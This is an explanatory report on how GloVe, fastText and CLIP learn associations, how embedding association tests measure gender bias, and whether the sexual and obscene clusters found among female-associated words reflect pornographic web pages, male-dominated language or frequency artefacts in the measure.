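# Sexual and offensive associations with women in word embeddings and in CLIP

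## How word vectors and CLIP learn associations, and how these are measured

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called its vector. A program computes the vectors from a large body of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Because people wrote the text, the vectors also reflect how people use language, including how they write about women. *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) examined two widely used embeddings trained on web pages. In one of them, the common words that lie closer to words for women than to words for men included groups of pornographic terms and sexual slurs.

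CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, represents images and texts as vectors in one shared space. It learned from 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. If web text links women with pornography, the texts around web images may do so too, and CLIP could learn that association. Interpreting experiments that test for this requires knowing how word embeddings and CLIP learn, and what the usual measure of association can and cannot detect.

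### Static word embeddings

GloVe and fastText, the two embeddings in the 2022 study, are static, meaning that each word has one fixed vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. For example, "crane" has the same vector whether it means the machine or the bird.

GloVe, developed at Stanford University, starts by counting which words appear near each other (Pennington, Socher and Manning, *GloVe*, 2014). For every word in the text, a program records which other words stand within ten places on either side. An immediate neighbour adds 1 to the tally for that pair, and a word five places away adds one fifth. A very large table, X, holds the tally for each pair of words *i* and *j*.

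The information about meaning sits in the ratios between tallies. In a text of 6 billion tokens (a token is a running word or punctuation mark), "solid" turns up near "ice" about nine times as readily as near "steam". For "gas" the ratio is 0.085, so it goes with "steam". "Water" goes with both words and "fashion" with neither, and their ratios come out close to 1 (1.36 and 0.96). Training looks for vectors that reproduce this pattern, by making the following hold as nearly as possible for every pair of words that occurs:

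$$w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j \approx \log X_{ij}$$

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The *b* terms, one for each word in the pair, correct for some words being common everywhere. The vectors start out random, and the program adjusts them step by step to reduce the squared errors. Rare pairs get less weight, and a cap on the weight stops the most frequent pairs from dominating. Each word ends up with two vectors, one as a centre word and one as a neighbour, and their sum is the published vector.

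Two words therefore get similar vectors when they appear in similar contexts, whether or not they often appear together. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) give an example in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers tend not to mention gender when it is the one readers expect. Counting these pairs would associate nursing with men, yet the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female". Similarly, a pornographic term can have a vector close to that of "woman" even if the two words don't often appear in the same sentence.

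The usual measure of how near two vectors are is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of two vectors, because it divides out their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, it is 1 for the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4), and 0.8 for (1, 2) and (2, 1). The same arithmetic applies to real word vectors, which usually have 300 numbers. The Stanford NLP Group, which maintains GloVe, lists "frogs", "toad" and "litoria" (a genus of tree frogs) among the words nearest to "frog". However, cosine similarity doesn't show in which respect two words are alike. "Man" and "woman" are near each other because both describe human beings, even though they are also opposites.

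Both embeddings in the 2022 study learned from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected by a non-profit of the same name. The GloVe version used 840 billion tokens from the 2014 archive and covers 2.2 million words. The fastText version used 600 billion tokens from the May 2017 archive and covers 2 million words. *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (Mikolov, Grave and colleagues, 2017) describes how Facebook's researchers trained the fastText version by prediction instead of counting. The program takes the words around a gap and adjusts the vectors until the missing word scores higher than a handful of words drawn at random. This differs from GloVe less than it seems to, since both methods rely on which words occur together.

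How the text is prepared may matter more. Mikolov and colleagues kept only English documents, discarded those of low quality and removed repeated sentences, which they found very important for the result. A phrase that spam pages repeat a million times is counted a million times unless the copies are removed, and pornographic spam is an obvious candidate for such repetition. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) acknowledge in *A New Pair of GloVes* that nobody carefully documented the exact data and preprocessing behind the 2014 GloVe vectors. This makes it hard to find out which pages put sexual words near "she".

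### How CLIP learns from images and captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers collected pairs of images and texts to train CLIP. They drew up a list of 500,000 search queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They then searched the internet for images whose accompanying text contained one of the queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each query. This cap partly balances the collection by preventing very common words from dominating it, as they can in a plain crawl. OpenAI has not published the pairs.

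The text in such collections often comes from alt text, the description of an image in a web page's code for people who cannot see it. LAION-400M, an open set of about 400 million image-text pairs released in 2021 as a counterpart to CLIP's data, uses alt text for its captions. Radford and colleagues refer more loosely to descriptions, comments and related text that occur with images.

CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. One neural network, the image encoder, turns each image into a vector, and another, the text encoder, does the same for each caption. A final step gives both vectors the same number of dimensions. The program then computes the cosine between every image vector and every caption vector in the batch. This produces more than a billion values, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. It uses the cosines to predict which caption belongs to each image and which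 image belongs to each caption. The error falls when true pairs score high and all other pairings score low. After each batch, both encoders are adjusted slightly to reduce the error, and training continues until the model has gone through the whole collection 32 times.

Suppose a training batch for CLIP contains three images, showing a dog on a beach, a red car and a woman in a raincoat, each with its caption. Comparing every image with every caption gives nine cosine similarities. Training pushes the three for matching pairs up and the other six down.

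CLIP learns by comparison, so a word in a caption is useful to the model to the extent that it helps match the caption to its image. The training objective has no term for whether a caption is accurate or decent. If websites put sexual words beside pictures of women far more often than beside other pictures, those words help with the matching, and the encoders can lower their error by moving the representations of those words closer to those of pictures of women.

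After training, CLIP uses the same cosine to label images. The user supplies candidate labels, usually inside a phrase such as "A photo of a dog", and the program chooses the label whose vector has the highest cosine with the image's vector. To search a collection, the user types a description and the program sorts the images by their cosine with it. The same method can rank images by how well they fit some quality. Some image generators also use CLIP's text encoder to encode their prompts, so what it has learned about a word can carry over to them.

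Small differences in cosine can have large effects when CLIP labels images. CLIP multiplies the cosines by a scale factor before turning them into probabilities, and Radford and colleagues capped this factor at 100. At 100, if there are only two labels and an image has a cosine of 0.26 with the first and 0.24 with the second, the first label gets a probability of 88 percent. The probabilities of the available labels always add up to 100 percent, so even an image that fits none of them is given a label.

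Radford and colleagues trained CLIP's text encoder from scratch, on the captions alone. Its training procedure is mathematically related to GloVe's, but it uses none of GloVe's vectors. Unlike GloVe, the encoder is a transformer, a network that reads a whole phrase and gives it one vector, so a word's contribution depends on the words around it. If both systems associate women with pornography, the likely reason is that they learned from similar material, but this is an inference, because the pages used to train GloVe are poorly documented and CLIP's image-caption pairs are secret.

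### Association tests and effect sizes

The first studies of gender in word vectors were about work and home. Bolukbasi and colleagues used arithmetic to solve analogies with vectors trained on Google News articles. When they subtracted the vector for "man" from that for "computer programmer" and added "woman", they got "homemaker". They also ranked occupations on a scale from "she" to "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" extreme, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" extreme. Sexual language was a minor part of the results, but one analogy paired "coward" for "he" with a sexual slur for "she".

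The tests now in common use go back to *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; journal version 2017). The paper adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how fast people sort words or pictures into categories, on the assumption that people are quicker when a pairing fits what they already associate. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan replaced reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors. Using GloVe vectors, they reproduced a range of known human biases, from the harmless preference for flowers over insects to the association of men with careers and women with family.

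The simplest version, the single-category test or SC-WEAT, takes one word *w* and asks whether it lies closer to a set A of reference words or to a set B:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)}{\text{std}_{x \in A \cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

The numerator is the difference between two average cosines. The denominator is the standard deviation of all the cosines together, which measures their spread. The result, *d*, is the effect size. In the 2022 study, A contained "female", "she", "her", "hers", "woman", "girl", "daughter" and "sister", and B contained the eight male counterparts, so a positive *d* marks a female-associated word and a negative *d* a male-associated one. By a convention from psychology, 0.20 is small, 0.50 medium and 0.80 large. *Artificial Intelligence, Bias, and Ethics* (Caliskan, 2023) reports that "scientist" is male-associated in GloVe,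 with an effect size of 0.80.

The two-group test, WEAT, compares two sets of words X and Y, say male and female words, by their leaning towards A or B, say science or the arts. It first computes for each word the difference of averages from the top line above, here written *s*, and then compares the two sets:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\,s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

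Caliskan reports a *d* of 1.24 for the association of men and women with science and the arts. Both tests produce a p-value. In the single-word test, the program shuffles the reference words between A and B and checks how often a random split gives a stronger association than the real one. Two sets of eight words can be split in 12,870 ways, which is enough to recognise a chance result.

A small calculation shows how *d* behaves. Take a word P with cosines of 0.50 and 0.40 to two female words, and 0.30 and 0.20 to two male words. The averages are 0.45 and 0.25, so the difference is 0.20. The four cosines have a sample standard deviation of 0.129, and 0.20 divided by 0.129 is 1.55, far above the threshold for "large". (The population version of the standard deviation, which divides by four instead of three, would give 1.79. With sixteen reference words the choice shifts *d* by only about 3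 percent.) The words Q and R, equally invented, have other cosines:

| Word | Cosines with female words | Cosines with male words | Difference of averages | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.129 | 1.55 |
| Q | 0.36, 0.35 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 1.55 |
| R | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.330 | 0.45 |

Q is almost equally close to the male and female words, yet it gets the same "large" score as P, whose gap is ten times wider. R's gap is more than seven times Q's, but its score counts as "small" because its cosines are widely spread. The score *d* measures how cleanly a word's cosines with the female reference words separate from its cosines with the male ones. It approaches its maximum of 2 when all the female words give one value and all the male words give another, however close the two values are.

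The score is also relative because it compares a word's association with women to its association with men. A word can therefore be strongly female-associated while lying far from both, so a large *d* does not mean that the word is one of the nearest neighbours of "woman". A large value may also partly reflect how an embedding distributes its vectors through the space, a possibility that *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explicitly leaves open.

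Researchers apply the same formulas to CLIP by replacing some or all of the word vectors with image vectors. These versions are called embedding association tests (EATs). Because CLIP multiplies similarities by a scale factor of 100, even a gap of 0.02 between two labels can make one much more probable than the other, while a gap of 0.002 barely changes the odds. Both gaps can produce the same effect size. The effect size is therefore good evidence that an association exists and of its direction, but weaker evidence of how the association affects a system's output. Measuring that effect requires examining the labels, rankings or pictures themselves.

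Models that give a word a different vector in each context have replaced static embeddings in much everyday language software. But Carlson and colleagues released new GloVe vectors in 2025, partly because the old vocabulary lacked "covid". They still see a use for static embeddings where data or computing power is limited and where researchers want to interpret what a model has learned. They trained the new vectors on Wikipedia, newswire and a 220-billion-token mix of web pages, Reddit posts and books. They tested them on vocabulary, analogies, word similarity and the recognition of names, but not on gender.

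Bias research has largely moved on to newer models. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, treat the 2016 and 2017 findings as the start of the field and apply a descendant of the 2016 technique to a Dutch language model. They find that an explicit "she" often fails to override the model's male default for a profession. Static vectors still reflect their training text fairly directly, which makes them useful for studying how people write about women on the web. Caliskan and colleagues defended their use in 2022 as a tool for analysing bias in the training corpus. CLIP's vectors pass through two deep networks and depend on pictures as well as words, so a result from GloVe is a reason to test CLIP but can't replace that test.

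## Sexual and profane words among GloVe's female-associated vocabulary

Most tests of gender in word vectors check whether the vectors reproduce a stereotype that psychologists already know. Such a test can't reveal an association with pornography unless someone includes pornographic words in it. In 2022, Caliskan and colleagues instead scored words for gender regardless of subject, used a program to sort the strongly gendered ones into groups, and then looked at what the groups were about.

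### From gender scores to clusters

Each word got a score *d* from the single-category test. The researchers built the female list from the 1,000 most frequent GloVe words with a *d* of at least 0.50 and a p-value below 0.05. They built the male list in the same way from words with a *d* of −0.50 or lower. The p-value condition is stricter. With eight reference words on each side, a one-sided shuffle test gives a p-value of about 0.16 for a *d* of 0.50, and the p-value drops below 0.05 only when *d* passes roughly 0.82. Nearly every listed word should therefore have an effect that counts as large.

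GloVe's most common words are mostly associated with men, so the researchers had to go further into rare vocabulary to collect 1,000 female words than they did for men. The test associates 93 of the 100 most frequent words with men, 774 of the first 1,000, 65 percent of the first 10,000 and 55 percent of the first 100,000. Caliskan and colleagues call this a masculine default, though part of it may come from the test, since *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) reports that frequent GloVe words tend to score as male and rarer ones as female. Among the first 10,000 words, 1,187 have a large male association and 611 have a large female one. A sexual word associated with men could be missing from the male list because it is too rare.

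The fastText vectors also associate more of the most frequent words with men, at 651 of the first 1,000. The authors suggest that the representation of women online improved between the 2014 text used for GloVe and the 2017 text used for fastText. It may have, but the two embeddings also differ in algorithm and in how their makers cleaned the text. Among the first 100,000 words, the male-associated share is slightly higher in fastText than in GloVe, at 57 percent.

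The researchers then sorted the words in each list into groups with a standard procedure called k-means. It places a chosen number of centre points among the vectors, assigns each word to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The researchers chose eleven groups by the "elbow" method, adding groups until one more no longer made them much tighter. They named each group after reading its words.

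| Female-associated cluster | Examples | Male-associated cluster | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising Words | CLICK, FREE, SAVE | Adventure and Music | Guitar, Hero, Wolf |
| Beauty and Appearance | cute, dress, perfume | Big Tech | API, Google, Linux |
| Celebrities and Modeling | blogger, magazine, photos | Engineering and Automotive | BMW, Engine, Truck |
| Cooking and Kitchen | bake, recipe, teaspoon | Engineering and Electronics | circuit, physics, software |
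| Fashion and Lifestyle | Bag, Jewelry, Wedding | God and Religion | Bible, God, praise |
| Female Names | Alice, Julia, Olivia | Male Names | Adam, CEO, Richard |
| Health and Relationships | allergy, marriage, pregnant | Non-English Tokens | del, et, que |
| Luxury and Lifestyle | bathroom, cruise, spa | Numbers, Dates, and Metrics | 1500, acres, ft |
| Obscene Adult Material | nude, webcam, xxx | Sports | basketball, coach, victory |
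| Sexual Profanities | Amateur, Naked, Porn | Sports and Cities | Baseball, Chicago, NBA |
| Web Article Titles | Diet, Therapy, Yoga | War and Violence | army, kill, prison |

The groups are less coherent than their names suggest. "Celebrities and Modeling", for example, also contains "membrane", "null" and "triangle". Researchers can check such groups by asking outsiders to pick out a word that doesn't belong. Chang and McKeown (2019) did this in *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language*, a study of celebrity news and student reviews of computer science professors. They showed people four words from one cluster and one random word. People identified the random word 53 percent of the time for celebrity news and 49 percent for the reviews, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Most of the words in GloVe's two sexual clusters would probably pass this test easily,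 but the looser groups might not.

### Inside the two sexual clusters

Two of the eleven female clusters are sexual or obscene, and none of the male ones is. The study's appendix lists 67 entries under Obscene Adult Material and 40 under Sexual Profanities, which together make up 107 of the 1,000 female-associated words. GloVe gives "Teen" and "teen" separate vectors, so this total counts 26 words twice, once with a capital and once without. Ignoring capitals leaves 81 different words. The two clusters separate capitalised from lower-case forms and differ little in subject matter. The authors attribute this split to capitals being more common in the titles and headings of web pages.

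Only about five of the 107 entries are slurs for women. Most of the rest resemble labels on a pornography site. They name sexual acts and body parts, but also formats ("pics", "galleries", "movies", "webcam") and types of performer ("Amateur", "mature", "blonde", "teen").

Many of these words are innocent in other contexts, and Caliskan and colleagues single out several of them, including "girl", "Mom", "teen" and "movies". "Girl" is one of the eight female reference words, and its cosine with itself is 1, so its female association is partly built in. That doesn't explain why it is grouped with pornographic terms, because k-means clusters the word vectors without using the gender scores. The reference words "she", "her", "hers", "woman" and "sister" are instead in Health and Relationships, alongside "diabetes" and "therapist". The male words "he" and "man" are in God and Religion, but k-means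 assigns every word to the nearest of eleven clusters even if none fits well, so this doesn't show that GloVe represents men as divine.

Capitalised "Mom", "Moms" and "Wife" are in a sexual cluster, but lower-case "mom", "moms", "mother" and "wives" are in Health and Relationships. If capitals mostly come from titles, then "Mom" got its sexual neighbours from the titles of web pages, while in running text the same word appeared alongside words about parenting and pregnancy.

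Research on pornographic video titles is consistent with this. *Sexual violence as a sexual script in mainstream online pornography*, by Vera-Gray, McGlynn and colleagues, analysed the video titles on the landing pages of the three most popular pornography sites in the United Kingdom. A summary of the same title by the campaign group Culture Reframed reports that "teen" was the most frequent word in the 131,738 titles. One title in eight described sexual violence as the researchers defined it, most commonly sexual activity between family members. The titles are more recent than GloVe's text, so they show what such pages tend to contain but do not establish what was in the 2014 crawl.

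"Asian" is also in a sexual cluster. The body of the 2022 paper lists it under Obscene Adult Material, but the appendix lists it under Sexual Profanities. The paper interprets this association as evidence of bias against women of a particular ethnicity. "Ebony", which pornography sites use as a label for Black women, is in both clusters, but the paper doesn't comment on it.

### Male dominance or pornographic pages

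Caliskan and colleagues interpret the clusters as a reflection of male dominance of language and culture. They argue that ordinary words for girls and women have taken on sexual meanings from the contexts in which people use them. They write that the identity of girls and women is "being created by male desires and preferences".

A simpler explanation is that pornographic pages are common in the crawl and repeat a small set of words in their titles and captions. Because GloVe learns a word's vector only from the words that appear near it, a word used heavily on these pages will end up close to the rest of their vocabulary, regardless of what it means elsewhere.

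This can happen even if pornography is a small part of the crawl. Suppose that one word in a hundred comes from a pornographic page, and that "teen" is a hundred times as frequent on those pages as on others. Then about half of the occurrences of "teen" in the crawl come from pornographic pages. The one-in-a-hundred figure is hypothetical but plausible. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, searched 5.8 million pages from the late-2020 Common Crawl for terms taken from adult websites. They found at least one such term on 2.36 percent of the pages and ten or more on 0.73 percent.

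Luccioni and Viviano also ranked the pages by how closely their language resembled high-quality text and divided them into thirds. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 1.98 percent of the worst third and 0.08 percent of the best, so cleaning can greatly affect how much sexual text remains. There is no record of how the GloVe text was cleaned.

The 2020 figure is also not a reliable guide to 2014, because the share of pornography in the crawl varies a great deal by year and language. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) cites an earlier finding that pornography exceeded 10 percent for 11 languages in CCAligned, a collection of translated web text built from Common Crawl. The variation over time is clearest for Chinese. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues sampled the Chinese part of the crawl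 for each year from 2021 to 2026 and classified its frequent strings of three or more Chinese characters. Adult content made up 25 percent of these strings in 2021, 56 percent in 2023, 28 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2026. These are not shares of pages, since the count leaves out most ordinary words, which are shorter. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained no word vectors, but an embedding trained on the 2026 crawl without heavy filtering would have a great deal of pornography to learn from. Adult content also accounts for 76 percent of the counted strings in the Chinese part of OSCAR but 0.3 percent in that of mC4, although both public datasets derive from Common Crawl.

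The presence of pornography in the training data does not fully explain the clusters, because pornography shows men too. If its titles and captions described men as often and in the same terms as women, its vocabulary would be about equally close to both sets of reference words, and the *d* scores would be near zero. The clusters are therefore good evidence that pornographic text on the English-language web is mainly about women. They can't show whether people also sexualise women and girls when they write about anything else, which is where the two explanations differ.

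Removing the pornographic pages from a crawl, training GloVe again and repeating the clustering would show whether those pages are a sufficient explanation. They would be if "girl" and "teen" then clustered with words for children and families, but if the two words stayed close to sexual words, the problem would be wider. Caliskan and colleagues did not have GloVe's original text, but Common Crawl's archives are public, so a close substitute is possible. An easier check would compare the clusters with a word list from pornography, such as the one that Mach (2022), in *Smitten by the Written*, compiled from 17,000 titles on Pornhub. A close match would favour pornographic pages as the explanation, though it wouldn't rule out sexualised language elsewhere.

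### Sexual words in other embeddings and other text

Until someone runs that experiment, the next best evidence comes from comparing different kinds of text. Four years before the GloVe clusters appeared, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, had found sexual words near women's names without using any gendered reference words. Their program took first names from US birth records and sorted them by their vectors into twelve groups, which differed by gender, ethnicity and age. It also sorted 30,000 common lower-case words into 64 categories and, for each group of names, picked the three words in a category most strongly associated with that group. To test whether the matches could be due to chance, the researchers randomly rotated the word vectors 10,000 times while keeping the name vectors fixed, and counted how often a rotation gave an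 equally strong match.

They then asked American crowd workers which names society would stereotypically connect with each set of words, and how offensive the connection was. In GloVe, one of the most offensive matches linked "pornstar", "hottie" and "nubile" to a group of names that is 89 percent female, including Kylee and Tayla. In fastText, "maid", "busty" and a censored slur matched a group that is 93 percent female and 64 percent Hispanic, including Alejandra and Fabiola. Caliskan and colleagues published their clusters for GloVe only, but the fastText match suggests that the association isn't peculiar to one algorithm.

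Men's names were also associated with offensive words. One fastText group of names, which is 94 percent male and includes Marquell and Dakari, was associated with a racial slur, another censored slur and "dreads". In these results, the sexes differ in their association with sexual words, not with offensive words in general.

Swinger and colleagues ran the same program on vectors trained on Google News, where the most offensive matches concerned crime, immigration and South Asia. The word "stripper" did appear beside "supermodel" and "beauty queen" for a group that is 85 percent female, but the explicit vocabulary came from the two embeddings trained on web pages. We would expect this under the plainer explanation, because newspapers print little pornography.

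Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, come closest to a controlled comparison. They ranked words by the gap between their cosine similarities to the average female and average male reference vectors, clustered the most gendered words, and labelled the clusters by topic with a dictionary-based program. For Google News, the labels that leaned most clearly towards women included clothes, anatomy, personal care and judgements of appearance. The researchers then trained new vectors on two Reddit forums about dating. In r/TheRedPill, part of a network of misogynist communities, anatomy was the most common label among the female clusters and intimate or sexual relationships the second. These labels ranked 25th and 30th among the male clusters. In r/dating_advice, which removes sexist remarks, they found no physical or sexual stereotyping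 of women, and judgements of appearance leaned towards men.

The Reddit result supports part of what Caliskan and colleagues argue. Sexual words clustered on the female side even though the members of r/TheRedPill were discussing women rather than advertising videos. This clustering depends on who writes and what the moderators allow. The contrast with r/dating_advice shows that it isn't an inevitable result of writing about women and sex. However, both forums are much smaller than a web crawl, and r/TheRedPill is not typical of the web.

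The pattern is milder in more ordinary writing. Chang and McKeown found "girl" and "mom" among the nouns that celebrity magazines use unusually often for women, but they appeared alongside "wedding", "gown" and "pregnancy". Students reviewing computer science professors used "hot" and "beautiful" more for women, and "brilliant" and "knowledgeable" more for men. These comparisons suggest that pornographic pages are the main source of the explicit words in GloVe. They also show that newspapers, magazines and course reviews have a weaker tendency to describe women by their looks.

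### Why female-associated words are also rated as pleasant

In their 2022 study, Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender scores with a lexicon in which people had rated about 20,000 English words for pleasantness, arousal (how active or passive a word is) and dominance (how much control it conveys). Words associated with women were slightly more pleasant, which seems to conflict with the sexual clusters. Words associated with men were higher in arousal and dominance.

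Female association correlates only weakly with pleasantness. Over the whole lexicon, Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, is 0.07 in GloVe and 0.14 in fastText. Among words with a large gender score in either direction, it rises to 0.17 and 0.22. Even at 0.22, one ranking accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Dominance has a stronger, negative correlation with female association in GloVe, at −0.20 over the whole lexicon and −0.28 among the words with large scores. In fastText, that correlation stays between −0.07 and −0.09.

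Both findings can be true because they describe different sets of words. The correlation covers nearly 20,000 words, including the words about flowers, cakes and weddings that fill the other female clusters. The 81 words in the sexual clusters are too few to change it much, even if the lexicon contained them all and people rated every one as unpleasant.

A word's pleasantness rating is also weak evidence of how people use it. In Ferrer and colleagues' data from r/TheRedPill, the female clusters about appearance had clearly positive sentiment scores, because words that praise a woman's looks are positive. *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities* (2020) reports that a cluster around "casual" from the same forum also scores as positive, though its words belong to talk about sleeping with as many women as possible. Caliskan and colleagues connect their result with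 the "women are wonderful" effect, a tendency to judge women as a group more favourably than men, but the lexicon can't distinguish that kind of favour from leering praise.

The pleasantness result may not hold generally either. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) tested first names instead of general vocabulary and reported no clear difference in sentiment between women's and men's names.

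### The warning about CLIP

Caliskan and colleagues acknowledge that merging a word's senses into one vector is a limitation, and it affects the sexual clusters too. "Facial" can be a beauty treatment, "latex" a material and "escort" a security detail. In Swinger and colleagues' Google News results, "hooker" appears for a mostly female group of names, but it probably refers to the rugby position, because it is in the sports category and next to "footy".

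The study also compares only women and men. It leaves other genders to later work because the words for them are rarer and their vectors less reliable. One of the slurs in the sexual clusters is a term for transgender women, so the association evidently extends to people the two sets of reference words were not designed to represent.

The authors also discuss systems that connect language with images. They name CLIP because they consider its training similar to GloVe's. They write that their results suggest such systems "may associate non-sexual text input with pornography" and with "toxic sexualized representations of women". They cite the audit of LAION-400M by Birhane and colleagues alongside this warning.

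The paper warns that innocent search terms such as "girl", "Mom" or "Asian" might lead to explicit pictures in an image search. It raises this as a possibility. Its experiments covered two word embeddings and no system that handles images.

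## Whether the word-vector finding is an artefact of measurement

The warning about CLIP starts from a list of words chosen by their score *d*. If the score partly measures something other than how people write about women, the list may be wrong. The most serious concern is word frequency, because the cosine similarity of two word vectors depends partly on how common the words are, whatever they mean, and "he" is much more common in English text than "she".

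### How frequency gets into a gender score

Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires describe the problem in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*. They used the same sixteen reference words as the 2022 study and scored words by the numerator of *d* alone. They began with published GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire, not the Common Crawl version. The 3,000 or so most frequent words tended to score as male, and rarer words as female. The pattern held when they trained their own GloVe vectors on the 2021 English Wikipedia.

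To test whether common words score as male because they really do appear in more male contexts in English, the researchers made five copies of Wikipedia with all the words in random order. In such a text no word has characteristic neighbours, so a sound measure should give every word a gender score near zero. In GloVe vectors trained on the scrambled text, frequency alone still made common words score as male, with large effects from about 10,000 occurrences upwards, and rare words score as female on average.

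The likely cause is that the male reference words are more common than the female ones. In Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times, and the eight male words together occur about three times as often as the eight female ones. In scrambled text, all common words have much the same random mix of neighbours, so training gives them similar vectors. The most common words therefore end up closer to "he" and "his" than to "she" and "her".

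Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, varied the frequency of "he" by deleting random Wikipedia sentences containing it until 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences were left, while "she" stayed above 3 million. Because the remaining sentences are a random sample, "he" still appears alongside the same kinds of words, and a measure of meaning should barely change. The researchers then scored 4,384 words that people had rated for gender, using only "she" and "he" as reference words.

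As "he" became rarer, the GloVe scores of words with more than 100,000 occurrences moved towards "she", while those of words with fewer than 10,000 moved towards "he". Once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". In fastText, words of every frequency moved towards "she". The researchers also trained the three methods they studied on scrambled text, using 78 combinations of settings, and similarity depended on word frequency in all of them.

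The alternative that the Buenos Aires group prefers uses counts from the text instead of vectors. It is based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), a standard measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

$$\text{bias}(x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{female words})}{P(x \mid \text{male words})}$$

The numerator is the share of words near the female reference words that are *x*, and the denominator is the same share for the male ones. If *x* makes up one in a thousand of the words near "she" and one in a thousand of those near "he", the score is zero, even though *x* occurs near "he" more than three times as often in total. This measure showed no clear dependence on frequency in either the real or the scrambled Wikipedia, though it leaned slightly male throughout.

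PMI has drawbacks for studying sexual words. It counts only words that occur near each other, and a pornographic title can describe a "blonde" without using any of the eight female reference words. It also requires the original text, which Caliskan and colleagues did not have for GloVe. Association tests on vectors remain common. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) describes WEAT as arguably the most popular benchmark for bias in word embeddings, and also uses PMI.

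### What the objection changes in the two word lists

The frequency objection does most damage to the count of male words, on which Caliskan and colleagues based their claim of a masculine default. Subtracting their cumulative counts from one another gives the share for each band of the vocabulary:

| Frequency rank | Male-associated in GloVe | Male-associated in fastText |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
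| 1,001 to 10,000 | 64% | 57% |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 54% | 56% |

The distortion would produce a steady fall like the one in GloVe. The flatter fastText figures may also be unreliable, because changing the frequency of "he" moved words of every frequency in fastText.

Some of the masculine default probably remains when word frequency is controlled for. *Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN* used longer lists, with 36 words for men and 38 for women, whose frequency ranks in Common Crawl did not differ significantly. This is close to what Valentini and colleagues suggest, choosing reference groups of similar average frequency. Thirty general words for people, such as "person" and "somebody", were still closer to the male words in fastText, with an average cosine of 0.16, against 0.14 for the female words. The result held when "he", "she", "man", "woman" and their variants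 were removed, and it also held in GloVe. But a gap of 0.02 is small, and it doesn't support the figure of 77 percent.

The comparison between the two 1,000-word lists is also weaker than it looks. Among GloVe's 10,000 most frequent words, 1,229 have a *d* above 0.50 on the female side and 2,686 on the male side. The p-value condition excludes roughly those with a *d* below 0.80, which leaves 611 female and 1,187 male words. If the qualifying words are spread evenly within each frequency band, the male list ends near rank 8,500 and the female list near rank 13,000 or beyond. About half of the female list would then be rarer than any word on the male list.

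The women's list would include a sexual word ranked 12,000th but the men's list would not, so the lack of a sexual cluster in the men's list is weak evidence that the web has no sexual vocabulary for men. Comparing lists drawn from the same range of ranks would be fairer.

None of this explains why so many of the female words are sexual. The distortion depends on how often a word occurs, so it should affect "webcam" and an equally common gardening word in the same way. Nearly two thirds of GloVe's words between ranks 1,001 and 10,000, where much of the female list comes from, score as male, so a sexual word from that range with a large female score differs from most words of similar frequency. Even beyond rank 10,000, the average word does not lean female.

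Frequency can't account for the clusters either. Vectors encode frequency, so k-means might partly separate common words from rare ones. But grouping pornographic terms with each other, and cooking terms with each other, requires information about which words occur in similar contexts, and scrambling the text destroys that information. Frequency could still cause errors for individual words, especially those that barely passed the threshold. A direct check would compare each sexual word's score with the scores of other words of the same frequency.

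### The test, the reference words and the clusters

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) made an older, mathematical criticism in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. They proved that WEAT can show a gender association for a word that the training text links equally with both reference words. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the vectors, and length depends on frequency, so the measured association is zero only if the two reference words are equally common. They thought this rarely matters for gender, because most gendered words have a counterpart of similar frequency. That is true of "boy" and "girl", which occur 124,000 and 142,000 times in the Wikipedia text, but not of "he" and "she".

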